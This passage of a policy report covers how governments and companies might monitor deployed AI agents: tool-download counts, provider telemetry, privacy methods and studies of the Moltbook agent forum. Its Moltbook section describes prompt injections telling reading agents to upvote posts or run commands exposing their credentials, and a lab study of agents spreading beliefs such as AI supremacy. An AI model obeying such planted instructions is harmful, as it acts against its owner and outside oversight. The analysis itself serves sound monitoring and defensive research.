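Companies build many tools for their own agents and never publish them. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. This omission is probably most serious in high-stakes work, because a bank, for example, has little reason to publish the tools its agents use to move money. The download figures also exclude ready-made connections inside products such as Anthropic's chatbot.

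A download shows only that someone, or an automated process, installed a server. A developer testing software may install the same server on a hundred new virtual machines, while a company may install it once and call it a million times. Stein warns that the download figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. To check this, Stein compared them with usage records from Smithery, which include some remote servers that need no download. IT tools accounted for about 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the main sample leans somewhat towards developers.

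Evidence from inside companies can better reflect actual use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how to find agents that employees use without permission. Agents' configuration files list their MCP servers, so scanning a company's computers can reveal which servers are set up even when no agent is running. The paper's detector reads only the files in each user's profile, so it misses servers that a programmer has set up for a single project. An outside authority would also need the company's permission, or a legal right, to scan its computers.

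General-purpose tools are harder to interpret because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a flight, file a tax return or download malware, and the count doesn't show which. As such tools spread, counting them will reveal less about what is happening in any one industry. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", published workflows that combine tools for a specific task. But if agents start building their own tools whenever they need them, Stein expects the method to stop being useful.

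The study also cannot show how agents affect one another. One of its categories covers tools for contacting other agents, but a list of such tools doesn't show which agents made contact or what happened next. The study also doesn't identify the model each agent runs on, so it lacks the figures needed to estimate joint failures. The growth in downloads is only a rough guide to the number of agents, and it doesn't measure their failures.

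For finance, Stein proposes measuring agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, and the correlation between their actions. These measurements would require records from payment systems and markets.

### Choosing a source of evidence

An appendix to Stein's study compares four ways for a government to learn how people use agents.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
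|---|---|---|
| Public tools | Early, cheap and easy to automate | Misses private tools and rarely identifies the users |
| News, job advertisements and company websites | Early, and often linked to a named company | Often short on detail |
| Interviews and surveys of regulated companies | Precise, and can cover private uses if answers are compulsory | Slow and labour-intensive |
| Usage data from model and agent providers | Broad, and can link activity to types of user | Requires access to private data and may miss the highest-stakes uses |

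The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase illustrates the difference in timing. A tool that gave agents access to a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced a wallet for agents on its website in mid-2025. When Stein wrote the study, such wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of regulated companies.

Stein recommends tool monitoring for exploratory questions, when a government does not yet know which uses matter. Surveys, interviews and usage data can then add detail. For example, an authority might notice a rise in payment servers, ask banks whether they use them, and request transaction records from those that do. An evaluation institute can take the first step alone, but the later steps increasingly call for a supervisor, which may be able to compel answers that a company could refuse to give an institute.

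### The project with the Bank of England

AISI already had a supervisor, the Bank of England, as a partner. The Bank's *The BoE’s approach to innovation in AI, DLT, quantum computing* dates the collaboration to 2025 and gives its purpose as understanding the risks that frontier AI agents might pose to financial stability. Stein describes the tool monitor as part of this collaboration and the payment count as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Elliot Jones and Andrew Walters of the Bank worked with Stein and two other AISI staff to make the monitor useful for government planning.

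AISI contributed the collection of tools and the method for classifying them. The Bank of England seems mainly to have contributed a use for the results. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw no evidence that financial companies had adopted agents in a way that would create systemic risk. It expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The payment count gives an early, partial view of that area.

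The Bank also has sources of information that AISI lacks. Breeden (2026) lists several in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability to a parliamentary committee. The Bank surveys companies about AI every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority, discusses AI with the companies it supervises, and meets market participants it does not regulate. Breeden also mentions simulations of trading agents and confirms that the Bank was still working closely with AISI in April 2026. Munday adds in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* that the Bank operates and oversees payment systems.

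The tool count shows what has recently become possible but not who is doing it, while the Bank can ask named companies about private uses. A survey every two years is too slow on its own when public tools multiplied 36-fold in 13 months. A natural next step would be to connect tools to actual payments. Companies are developing shared protocols for agent payments, such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the same Bank Underground post compares to a standard way for agents to get through a checkout. Stein leaves the search for traces of AP2 to future work.

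### The skills behind the count

Some of the work was close to what evaluators do every day. Stein had a model label thousands of tools and asked people to check a sample, much as AISI's testers do with transcripts. According to its list of publications, AISI also released a statistical method in 2025 for assessing models that grade other models' answers. Knowledge of how agents work helped too, since someone who lacked it might have counted servers without separating tools that read a file from tools that change it.

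Other parts of the work drew on knowledge from outside model testing. O\*NET comes from the study of labour markets, and Stein adapted the method for searching it from Anthropic's research on how people use Claude. Interpreting the downloads required knowledge of how programmers distribute software. Stein also had relevant experience, having co-authored a 2024 paper on governments' role in monitoring AI after deployment and a 2025 article on AI in the *Journal of Financial Stability*. AISI got some of the missing expertise from one researcher and some from a partnership, which suggests that an evaluation institute can fill such gaps fairly easily.

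The study did not attempt trading-style surveillance or map the connections between agents. Hiring specialists in those fields would have made little difference, because public code contains no record of agents' trades or contacts. AISI had no power to demand those records and would have had to ask for them to be shared voluntarily.

AISI could have continued the count without anyone's permission. Its summary links to a dashboard that, according to AISI, shows monthly installations from November 2024 to February 2026. By late November, AISI's blog listed 30 newer posts, many about model tests, but no follow-up to the count. *Detecting Shadow AI*, published that month, still cites the original figures.

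The ecosystem has probably changed a lot since February. In July, the security company Island reported in *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) that it had scanned 475,865 tools in 33,563 published server builds. Island counted differently, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate. It found potential security concerns in nearly half of the builds, including instructions to agents hidden in tool descriptions. A regular official count could track whether this problem is getting worse. Stein's method is largely automated and uses public data, so to repeat it, AISI or the Bank would mainly need to make it part of someone's job.

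## Company records of how agents are used

Stein could count the tools available to agents but not see what the agents did with them. Companies hold much of that information in their deployment telemetry.

A single action can leave records at several companies. When a travel company's agent books a hotel room through an MCP server, for example, the travel company can log the whole task. The model's developer receives the requests the agent sends to the model, and the server's operator receives the booking. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service.

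| Who holds the records | What the holder can see | What the holder cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests from all customers who use its models, including tool calls | The rest of its customers' systems, and agents on other developers' models |
| Deployer | Each step its own agents take, and any human approval | Other companies' agents |
| Tool provider | Requests to its own tool, from agents on any model | What the agent did before and afterwards |
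| Platform that passes requests to many models | Which model handled each request, and when | Requests sent directly to a developer, and models that companies run themselves |

### Anthropic's study of autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, the interface that connects customers' software to its models. The API serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same task. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all the work was software engineering.

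The researchers could not read customers' conversations. They used a privacy tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the tool. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool then drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and the counts.

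To measure unattended work, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder tasks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so a change in who uses the product may also affect it.

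Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both patterns to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every step. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The approval data also cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

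For the API sample, Claude judged the context of each tool call. It found some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80% of calls and some human involvement in 73%. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%). These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Claude classed 0.8% of actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

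A pre-release evaluation could not have produced these figures, because they depend on users and products as well as the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That estimate measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete, while Anthropic's turn lengths measure how long people let it work without interruption.

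### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic cannot tell whether a customer's staff review an agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's systems, or whether an agent's action had any effect. In one group of tool calls, agents were trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic could not determine whether the trades went through. Several of the groups it rated most dangerous appeared to be security tests.

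The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so an agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single payment. Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, so risky uses that only a few customers have adopted do not appear. A supervisor looking for early signs of danger might care most about those uses.

Anthropic analysed each API call in isolation and had data only on its own models, so it could not learn whether agents on OpenAI's or Google's models failed on the same day. This is the more serious gap for understanding an ecosystem of agents. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, which shows that it can continue such work, but more data from one developer does not show whether other developers' agents fail at the same time.

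### Records from a platform with many models

OpenRouter's records cover a wider range of models, because the platform passes users' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The researchers had no access to the text itself, so they used metadata such as the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool. To learn what people were doing, they used labels that OpenRouter had generated automatically for about 0.25% of prompts and responses. Users had agreed to this analysis in return for lower prices.

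By late 2025, models built to reason step by step handled more than half of all tokens, up from almost none at the start of the year. Programming's share grew from about 11% to over 50%, and tool calls also increased. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period.

The worked example in the first section needed such market shares, but OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. A large bank that buys directly from a developer would not appear in the data, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see models people run on their own machines. Their study is good evidence that metadata can reveal concentration across developers, but weaker evidence of how concentrated the whole ecosystem is.

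### CAISI's review of monitoring

In March 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a review titled *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The review drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216 in all, although the review also gives a total of over 250. Attendees included federal officials, developers, deployers, academics and independent evaluators.

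Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks that a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that the service runs consistently. Human factors monitoring studies how people interact with the system. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers wide downstream effects on people.

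Several of the challenges they list would also affect anyone monitoring an ecosystem. Logs are scattered across machines, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Companies share little information. A developer may not know how its model is being used unless the deployer monitors and reports this, and deployers have little incentive to disclose incidents. Logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, or information it has promised business customers it will keep private.

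Large-scale harm is hard to capture in incident reports because it may be spread across thousands of people without any of them noticing. One attendee said that finance already has refined ways of finding indicators of harm, while other sectors are still developing theirs. Organisations also struggle to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. Another attendee warned that a shortage of experts could lead to blind spots and overconfidence.

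Recruitment would address only the last of these problems, because the others are mostly about data, incentives and law. However, the review lists problems that practitioners and researchers mentioned, so it does not show how often each one prevents monitoring.

To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues limited the review to an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, excluding measurements of the wider ecosystem, such as adoption. None of the six categories covers contact between different companies' agents or correlated behaviour. The review also stopped collecting papers in June 2025, before much of the growth in agents' tools that Stein later measured. CAISI chose this scope, so the omission does not show that its staff lacked the ability to study interacting agents. But an authority that adopted the six categories as its monitoring plan could check every system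 carefully and still miss failures that arise between systems.

### Common formats and agent identifiers

Companies have to record events in compatible ways before they can combine their telemetry. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises records of what software does, is developing common names for agents' steps and MCP calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project had not officially released these conventions by 21 August. Existing software is supposed to keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two companies could both follow the standard and still produce records that must be converted before they can be combined.

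Even with a shared format, companies would need common definitions of the events that a supervisor wants to count, including failures. If an agent books the wrong hotel, for example, the software may record a successful tool call. Some of the definitions would depend on the industry.

Cost also limits what companies record. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that a bank could not practically log every reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers. The paper recommends more detailed logs for riskier deployments and gives the example of network security, where companies may record only one in every 1,000 packets of data.

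This kind of sampling works well for estimating one company's failure rate, but it can miss interactions between companies. If two companies each keep a random one in 1,000 of their records, the chance that both keep their record of a particular interaction is one in a million. They could instead use a rule that makes both select the same interactions, but that requires an identifier that appears in both sets of records.

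Chan and colleagues propose attaching identifiers to agents' outputs, for example in the header of a request to a website. An identifier might show only that some agent was involved, or it might identify the particular agent. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the companies responsible for it. A supervisor could use these identifiers to group failures by model and find agents that depend on a faulty MCP server. A separate identifier for each transaction would prevent the hotel booking from being counted three times, once in each company's log.

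NIST has begun work on standards for agent identity. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an identity must contain, whether it should last beyond a single task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. The paper's questions about identification concern agents within an organisation's own systems, but a supervisor would need identities that remain valid when an agent deals with another company.

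*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), which Stein co-authored, had already urged governments to support agent identifiers. But someone who wants to avoid detection can leave the identifier off. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could reject requests from agents that lack certain guarantees. This would probably work better for services that already check who their customers are, as banks do, than on the open web.

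### Estimating correlation from daily totals

Some forms of monitoring need much less information than a full log. In the first section's worked example, a supervisor could estimate the correlation r from how much the number of daily failures varies. A standard deviation of 55 failures among the 1,000 agents implies an r of about 0.3. Deployers would have to report only how many agents ran on each model and how many failed, not their conversations. The supervisor would still have to allow for changes in the number of agents and in their work.

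Even totals can reveal something about an individual. If someone knows how every other agent performed, the total shows how the remaining one did. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to published results. A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

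When ε is small, the results are almost equally likely whether or not a particular record is included. If one record can change a count by at most 1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8 failures, which would barely affect a measured spread of 55.

Privacy is harder to protect with daily monitoring, because an agent that runs all month contributes to every total. Under the simplest accounting, the daily values of ε add up. To keep their sum at 0.5 over 30 days, each day's noise would need a standard deviation of about 85, enough to obscure the spread of 55. But with 100,000 agents and the same r, the spread would be about 5,450 and the noise would still be 85, so differential privacy suits large populations of agents much better than small ones.

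These calculations protect one agent's records. A deployer may also want to hide how its whole business is doing. A deployer with 200 agents could change a day's total by up to 200, so the noise would have to be 200 times as large. Companies' trade secrets would therefore probably also need protection through contracts, legal limits on disclosure or secure computing.

### Tools for analysing confidential records

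Anthropic's privacy tool, Clio, relies on instructions to remove personal details, minimum group sizes and further checks, and offers no formal guarantee of this kind. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that such protections are hard to audit and may weaken as models change. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted conversations in a reconstruction of Clio and extracted a synthetic patient's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess. The attack weakened in very large samples, and differential privacy looked promising as a defence.

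Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because an attacker would not know when a study was collecting data. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from data it planned to publish, and the team identified no one. The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. That should improve privacy, but it will hide more of the rare uses that a supervisor might want to find.

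*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a stricter system. Devices upload data, and the service provider can see only totals, which carry a formal privacy guarantee. The system serves one provider with many devices, but several deployers could perhaps use a similar one to produce joint statistics without showing one another their records. They would first have to agree on formats and on which calculations to allow.

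On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. The agreement does not cover pooling telemetry from deployed agents, but it could give CAISI's staff experience with techniques that such pooling would need. It does not address how CAISI would persuade companies to take part.

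### Getting access

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an example of voluntary access. Research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each, and Anthropic ran the analyses on its servers. The contracts left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic kept the final decision on which results to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly where the descriptions revealed ways around its safeguards.

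The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the pilot's results in August. The company found the process slow and demanding for staff. The pilot excluded data from business accounts and API customers, so it could not show how companies' own agents behave. Each study drew a separate sample from a fixed period, which helps protect privacy but prevents researchers from following the same agents over time. An arrangement like this can answer a research question, but it would be too slow to warn of a spreading failure.

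A supervisor could negotiate broader contracts or offer something in return, as OpenRouter does with its discounts. Legislation can require companies to hand over records, as some EU rules do, but the records may not exist. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offered customers services without ordinary logging, and that one such service from Google kept logs for only 72 hours. An authority would need a right to see records, as well as rules on which records companies must keep and for how long.

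### Monitoring agents without watching their users

Collecting these records centrally could amount to surveillance. If people use agents to shop, write to doctors and manage money, the agents' logs can reveal much of their users' private lives. Chan and colleagues note that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this.

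A supervisor can do most of its work without detailed logs of users' activity. Daily counts can reveal correlated failures. Mapping which agents call which MCP servers requires identifiers, but not the content of the requests. Alarms can run on live activity without keeping a permanent log. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each authority the least detailed information, and the fewest records, that its task allows. They also suggest data trusts, in which users or accountable representatives decide how others may use the data.

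This reply is weaker once something has gone wrong. Investigators trying to find out why 300 agents failed together may need detailed records, some of which will identify users. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators should have to show a compelling need, or get approval from an independent adjudicator, before seeing such records. The US derivatives regulator already makes a similar exception, collecting identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts across brokers. A similar threshold for agents could concentrate detailed reporting on those that move large sums and exempt someone whose agent books a hotel room.

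## Moltbook, an open network of AI agents

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, with AI agents as members and humans as spectators. Agents could post in topic groups called submolts, comment on posts and vote for them. Agents belonging to thousands of people interacted there in public, whereas company records show an agent's interactions from only one side.

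Most of the agents used OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent. An agent joined by registering for an API key, which served as its password. Linking the account to a human operator was optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). OpenClaw activated the agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post.

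By 2 February, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not stop owners from registering millions more with a short program. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by 31 July, about 6% of the 2.9 million registered agents the site listed in June.

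Activity peaked in the second week. Posts then kept declining, while comments levelled off. Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the site was still running in late 2026.

### The exposed database

Schlicht had an AI assistant write the site's code. Within minutes of looking, Wiz found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what each user can read. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so the key gave access to 1.5 million agents' API keys, some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of those conversations contained keys for other companies' services, including OpenAI's.

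Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, and Wiz changed one to prove it. Wiz first contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed this write access about three hours later. Researchers therefore cannot be sure who wrote the posts from the site's first days, when it attracted the most attention.

### Three collections from one site

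Researchers could download posts through Moltbook's public API without asking permission. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the network that formed in the first 12 days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents that people were directing. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own groups.

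| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 |
| Li | 14 days in January and February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January to 31 July | 3,251,763 | 17,746,686 | 183,565 |

Li's study covers nearly the same days as Price and colleagues' but has eleven times as many posts. Li reports that the site was receiving almost 43,000 posts a day by 31 January, so Price and colleagues collected less than one busy day's posts. They warn that the API may have skipped posts at busy times. It also returned at most 100 comments per post and left out replies to comments. Their sample is therefore probably not random.

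### Building the network

To build the network, Price and colleagues first connected any two agents that had posted in the same submolt. This gave about 32 million connections among 10,191 agents, roughly 60% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many agents had posted in one general submolt. To correct for this, they gave each connection a weight of 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of agents that had posted in the submolt. A connection through a submolt with five agents has a weight of 1/4, and one through a submolt with 5,000 agents has a weight of about 1/5,000.

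With all the large submolts left out, 804 agents remained, in 99 clusters with a modularity of 0.90. Modularity is the share of connections that fall inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. Two equal clusters with no connections between them score 0.5, and ten such clusters score 0.9, so these agents formed small, almost separate groups. Among the 100 best-connected agents, the same method found 14 accounts that all promoted one cryptocurrency. A supervisor could use this method to look for coordinated campaigns.

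Price and colleagues built a second network by drawing an arrow from each commenter to the post's author. Reciprocity is the share of arrows matched by one in the opposite direction. If A and B comment on each other's posts, and C and D both comment on A's, two of the four arrows are matched, so reciprocity is 50%. On Moltbook it was about 1%.

Missing data make that figure too low. If a collection includes only a random half of the arrows, it will miss the returning arrow half the time, and the measured reciprocity will be half the true value. But the larger collections also show low reciprocity. Li found reciprocity 23 times lower among the agents classed as autonomous than in human social networks. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the patterns that arrows form among three accounts on Moltbook and on early Reddit. The pattern in which one account comments on two others and neither responds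 was more common on Moltbook, while patterns with replies were more common on Reddit. About three-quarters of Moltbook's active accounts never commented.

Betweenness measures how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. If A is connected only to B, and B is connected to C, anything passing from A to C must go through B. In the submolt network, the account with the highest betweenness scored about twice as high as the second and five times as high as the third. A monitor with few staff might watch accounts with high betweenness first, though sharing a submolt is weak evidence that anything passed between two agents.

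### Concentration

The Gini coefficient measures inequality as the average difference between two randomly chosen members of a group, divided by twice the group's mean. If four agents receive 1, 1, 1 and 7 upvotes, the coefficient is 0.45. It is 0 when all agents receive the same number and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group receives all the upvotes.

Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Without the top 16 accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still very high, at 0.837.

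However, upvotes may be a poor measure of attention. One post had 886,840 upvotes, or 52 for every human owner Wiz found. The public API gave only totals, so Price and colleagues could not see who had voted. Some of the inequality may come from owners voting with many accounts.

Comment counts were also easy to inflate. Li found four accounts that had written 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to less than a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) tested whether bots explained the inequality in agents' connections. Removing the accounts it flagged as bots lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.863 to 0.781, so a few hubs still dominated.

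### Copying and the spread of instructions

To find copied text, Price and colleagues used a language model to turn each post into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. Software then grouped similar lists. One post title, "Help my dream come true - uwu queen", appeared 413 times. In the ten largest groups, 836 of 2,659 posts were formulaic commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens or messages verifying an identity. By the paper's own counts, this boilerplate made up nearly a third of the ten largest groups and about 12% of all the posts that the software could group, although the paper describes it as nearly a third of all grouped posts. Li cites a separate study by Lin and colleagues in which about a third of messages duplicated viral templates.

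Identical posts do not prove that one agent copied another. One owner may run a hundred accounts from the same script, or many agents may follow the same suggestion from the site. To show copying, a researcher would need to know which agents had read the original before they posted.

Research on prompt injection has the same problem. A prompt injection is text meant to make any agent that reads it follow the writer's orders. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that counted 506 attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. Some attempts told the agent reading them to upvote a post or to run a command that included the agent's own credentials. *When Agents Talk* (2026) later sorted malicious activity on the site into 74 classes. These figures describe attempts, and an attempt spreads only if agents obey it and pass it on. If 200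 agents read a post and 1% obey and repost it, the post produces two copies and can keep spreading. If only 0.4% do, it produces fewer than one copy on average and dies out.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured such spread in the laboratory. They put six agents to work on a shared programming project and told one of them to spread a belief. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file ended up clearly advocating the belief. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. They concluded that self-spreading ideas pose a real but currently limited risk.

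Such spread would be harder to measure on Moltbook because outside researchers could see only what agents did on the site, not their memory files. If an agent read a post and then sent its owner's password to a stranger off the site, researchers would see the post but not the theft.

### Agents, owners and impostors

Every Moltbook agent had an owner who chose its instructions. Some owners let their agents post on their own, some told them what to write, and some people posted directly while posing as agents. In February the site introduced a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and slow for a person, but a person could have a model solve it.

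Li used the timing of posts to tell these cases apart. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt an agent at irregular times. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. None of six viral phenomena, including talk of consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

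Li used a 44-hour shutdown to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that the owners were paying attention, but they may still have left the writing to their agents. A shutdown can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 20 gaps between posts, has a coefficient of about 1.45 and would count as human-influenced unless the researcher left that gap out.

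Agents can post irregularly for other reasons too. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may wake because another account mentioned it, or miss a turn because its owner closed a laptop. Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but an automated agent may still be following its owner's orders to promote a coin. Li's other signals, such as promotional wording, had almost no association with timing. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human influence, but it also means the other signals do not corroborate the timing test.

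The share of posts directed by humans therefore remains unknown. This greatly weakens claims that agents invented religions or plotted against people. It has less effect on the findings about concentration and one-way comments, which describe accounts regardless of who was behind them, but those findings may not predict how agents would behave with less human direction. Wiz's findings about the database do not depend on who directed the posts.

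### Who studied Moltbook

The network studies came mostly from universities. Price and colleagues worked at Imperial College London and Cambridge, several of them in a centre for complexity science. Li was at Tsinghua University's school of economics and management, and Di Ciocco and colleagues were mainly physicists in Buenos Aires. The laboratory experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL. Wiz and an independent security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, each found the open database, and the news site 404 Media reported O'Reilly's discovery.

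None of these teams belonged to an evaluation institute. The report by Reid and colleagues has the name of Australia's AI Safety Institute on its cover, but its Moltbook figures come from other researchers. An institute could have done the same work without legal powers, because the posts were public. AISI was already collecting public data on agents' tools that February. An institute would have needed people who knew how to build and analyse a network, and it could have hired them or commissioned a university.

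Moltbook's operators had the data and could suspend accounts, but they lacked basic security skills and had set no limit on how fast an account could post. The researchers had the analytical skills but could not see the site's internal records or intervene. Price and colleagues finished their paper 15 days after they stopped collecting data, which is quick for research but far too slow to stop a spreading attack.

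### When no site sits in the middle

Almost anyone could send an agent to Moltbook, but every post, vote and private message passed through one site. Its database also linked agents to their owners, so the operators could have seen that one person controlled a hundred apparently independent accounts.

Open environments have no such site between the participants. Reid and colleagues point out that, by default, this leaves no central place to monitor from and no operator to do the monitoring. If a traveller's agent contacts a hotel's agent directly, each side may keep a record, but nobody has a list of all such contacts from which to calculate reciprocity or find the hubs. Reid and colleagues mention several possible substitutes, including monitoring by groups of volunteer organisations and statistical methods for incomplete data. They consider these methods immature, and nobody has settled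 which institution would run them.

Voluntary reporting could leave a monitor unable to trace most harmful instructions that pass through several organisations. Suppose that a random 20% of organisations report all their agents' contacts and can identify the other party each time. A contact between two organisations goes unreported only if neither takes part, so the monitor sees 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of contacts. That may be enough to estimate how often agents return a contact, but the monitor could trace a harmful instruction through a whole chain of five organisations only about 6% of the time. Real volunteers would not be a random sample, because organisations with something to hide would probably be the least willing to report.

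## The 2010 Flash Crash and market surveillance

Financial regulators were dealing with automated traders that react to one another long before companies deployed AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped within minutes to almost 1,000 points below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss. Two federal regulators investigated the Flash Crash, as it became known. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in stocks and stock options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Both employed economists and could demand records from the firms they regulated, so they had much of what an evaluation institute lacks, but they still needed nearly five months to publish a full explanation.

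### The crash minute by minute

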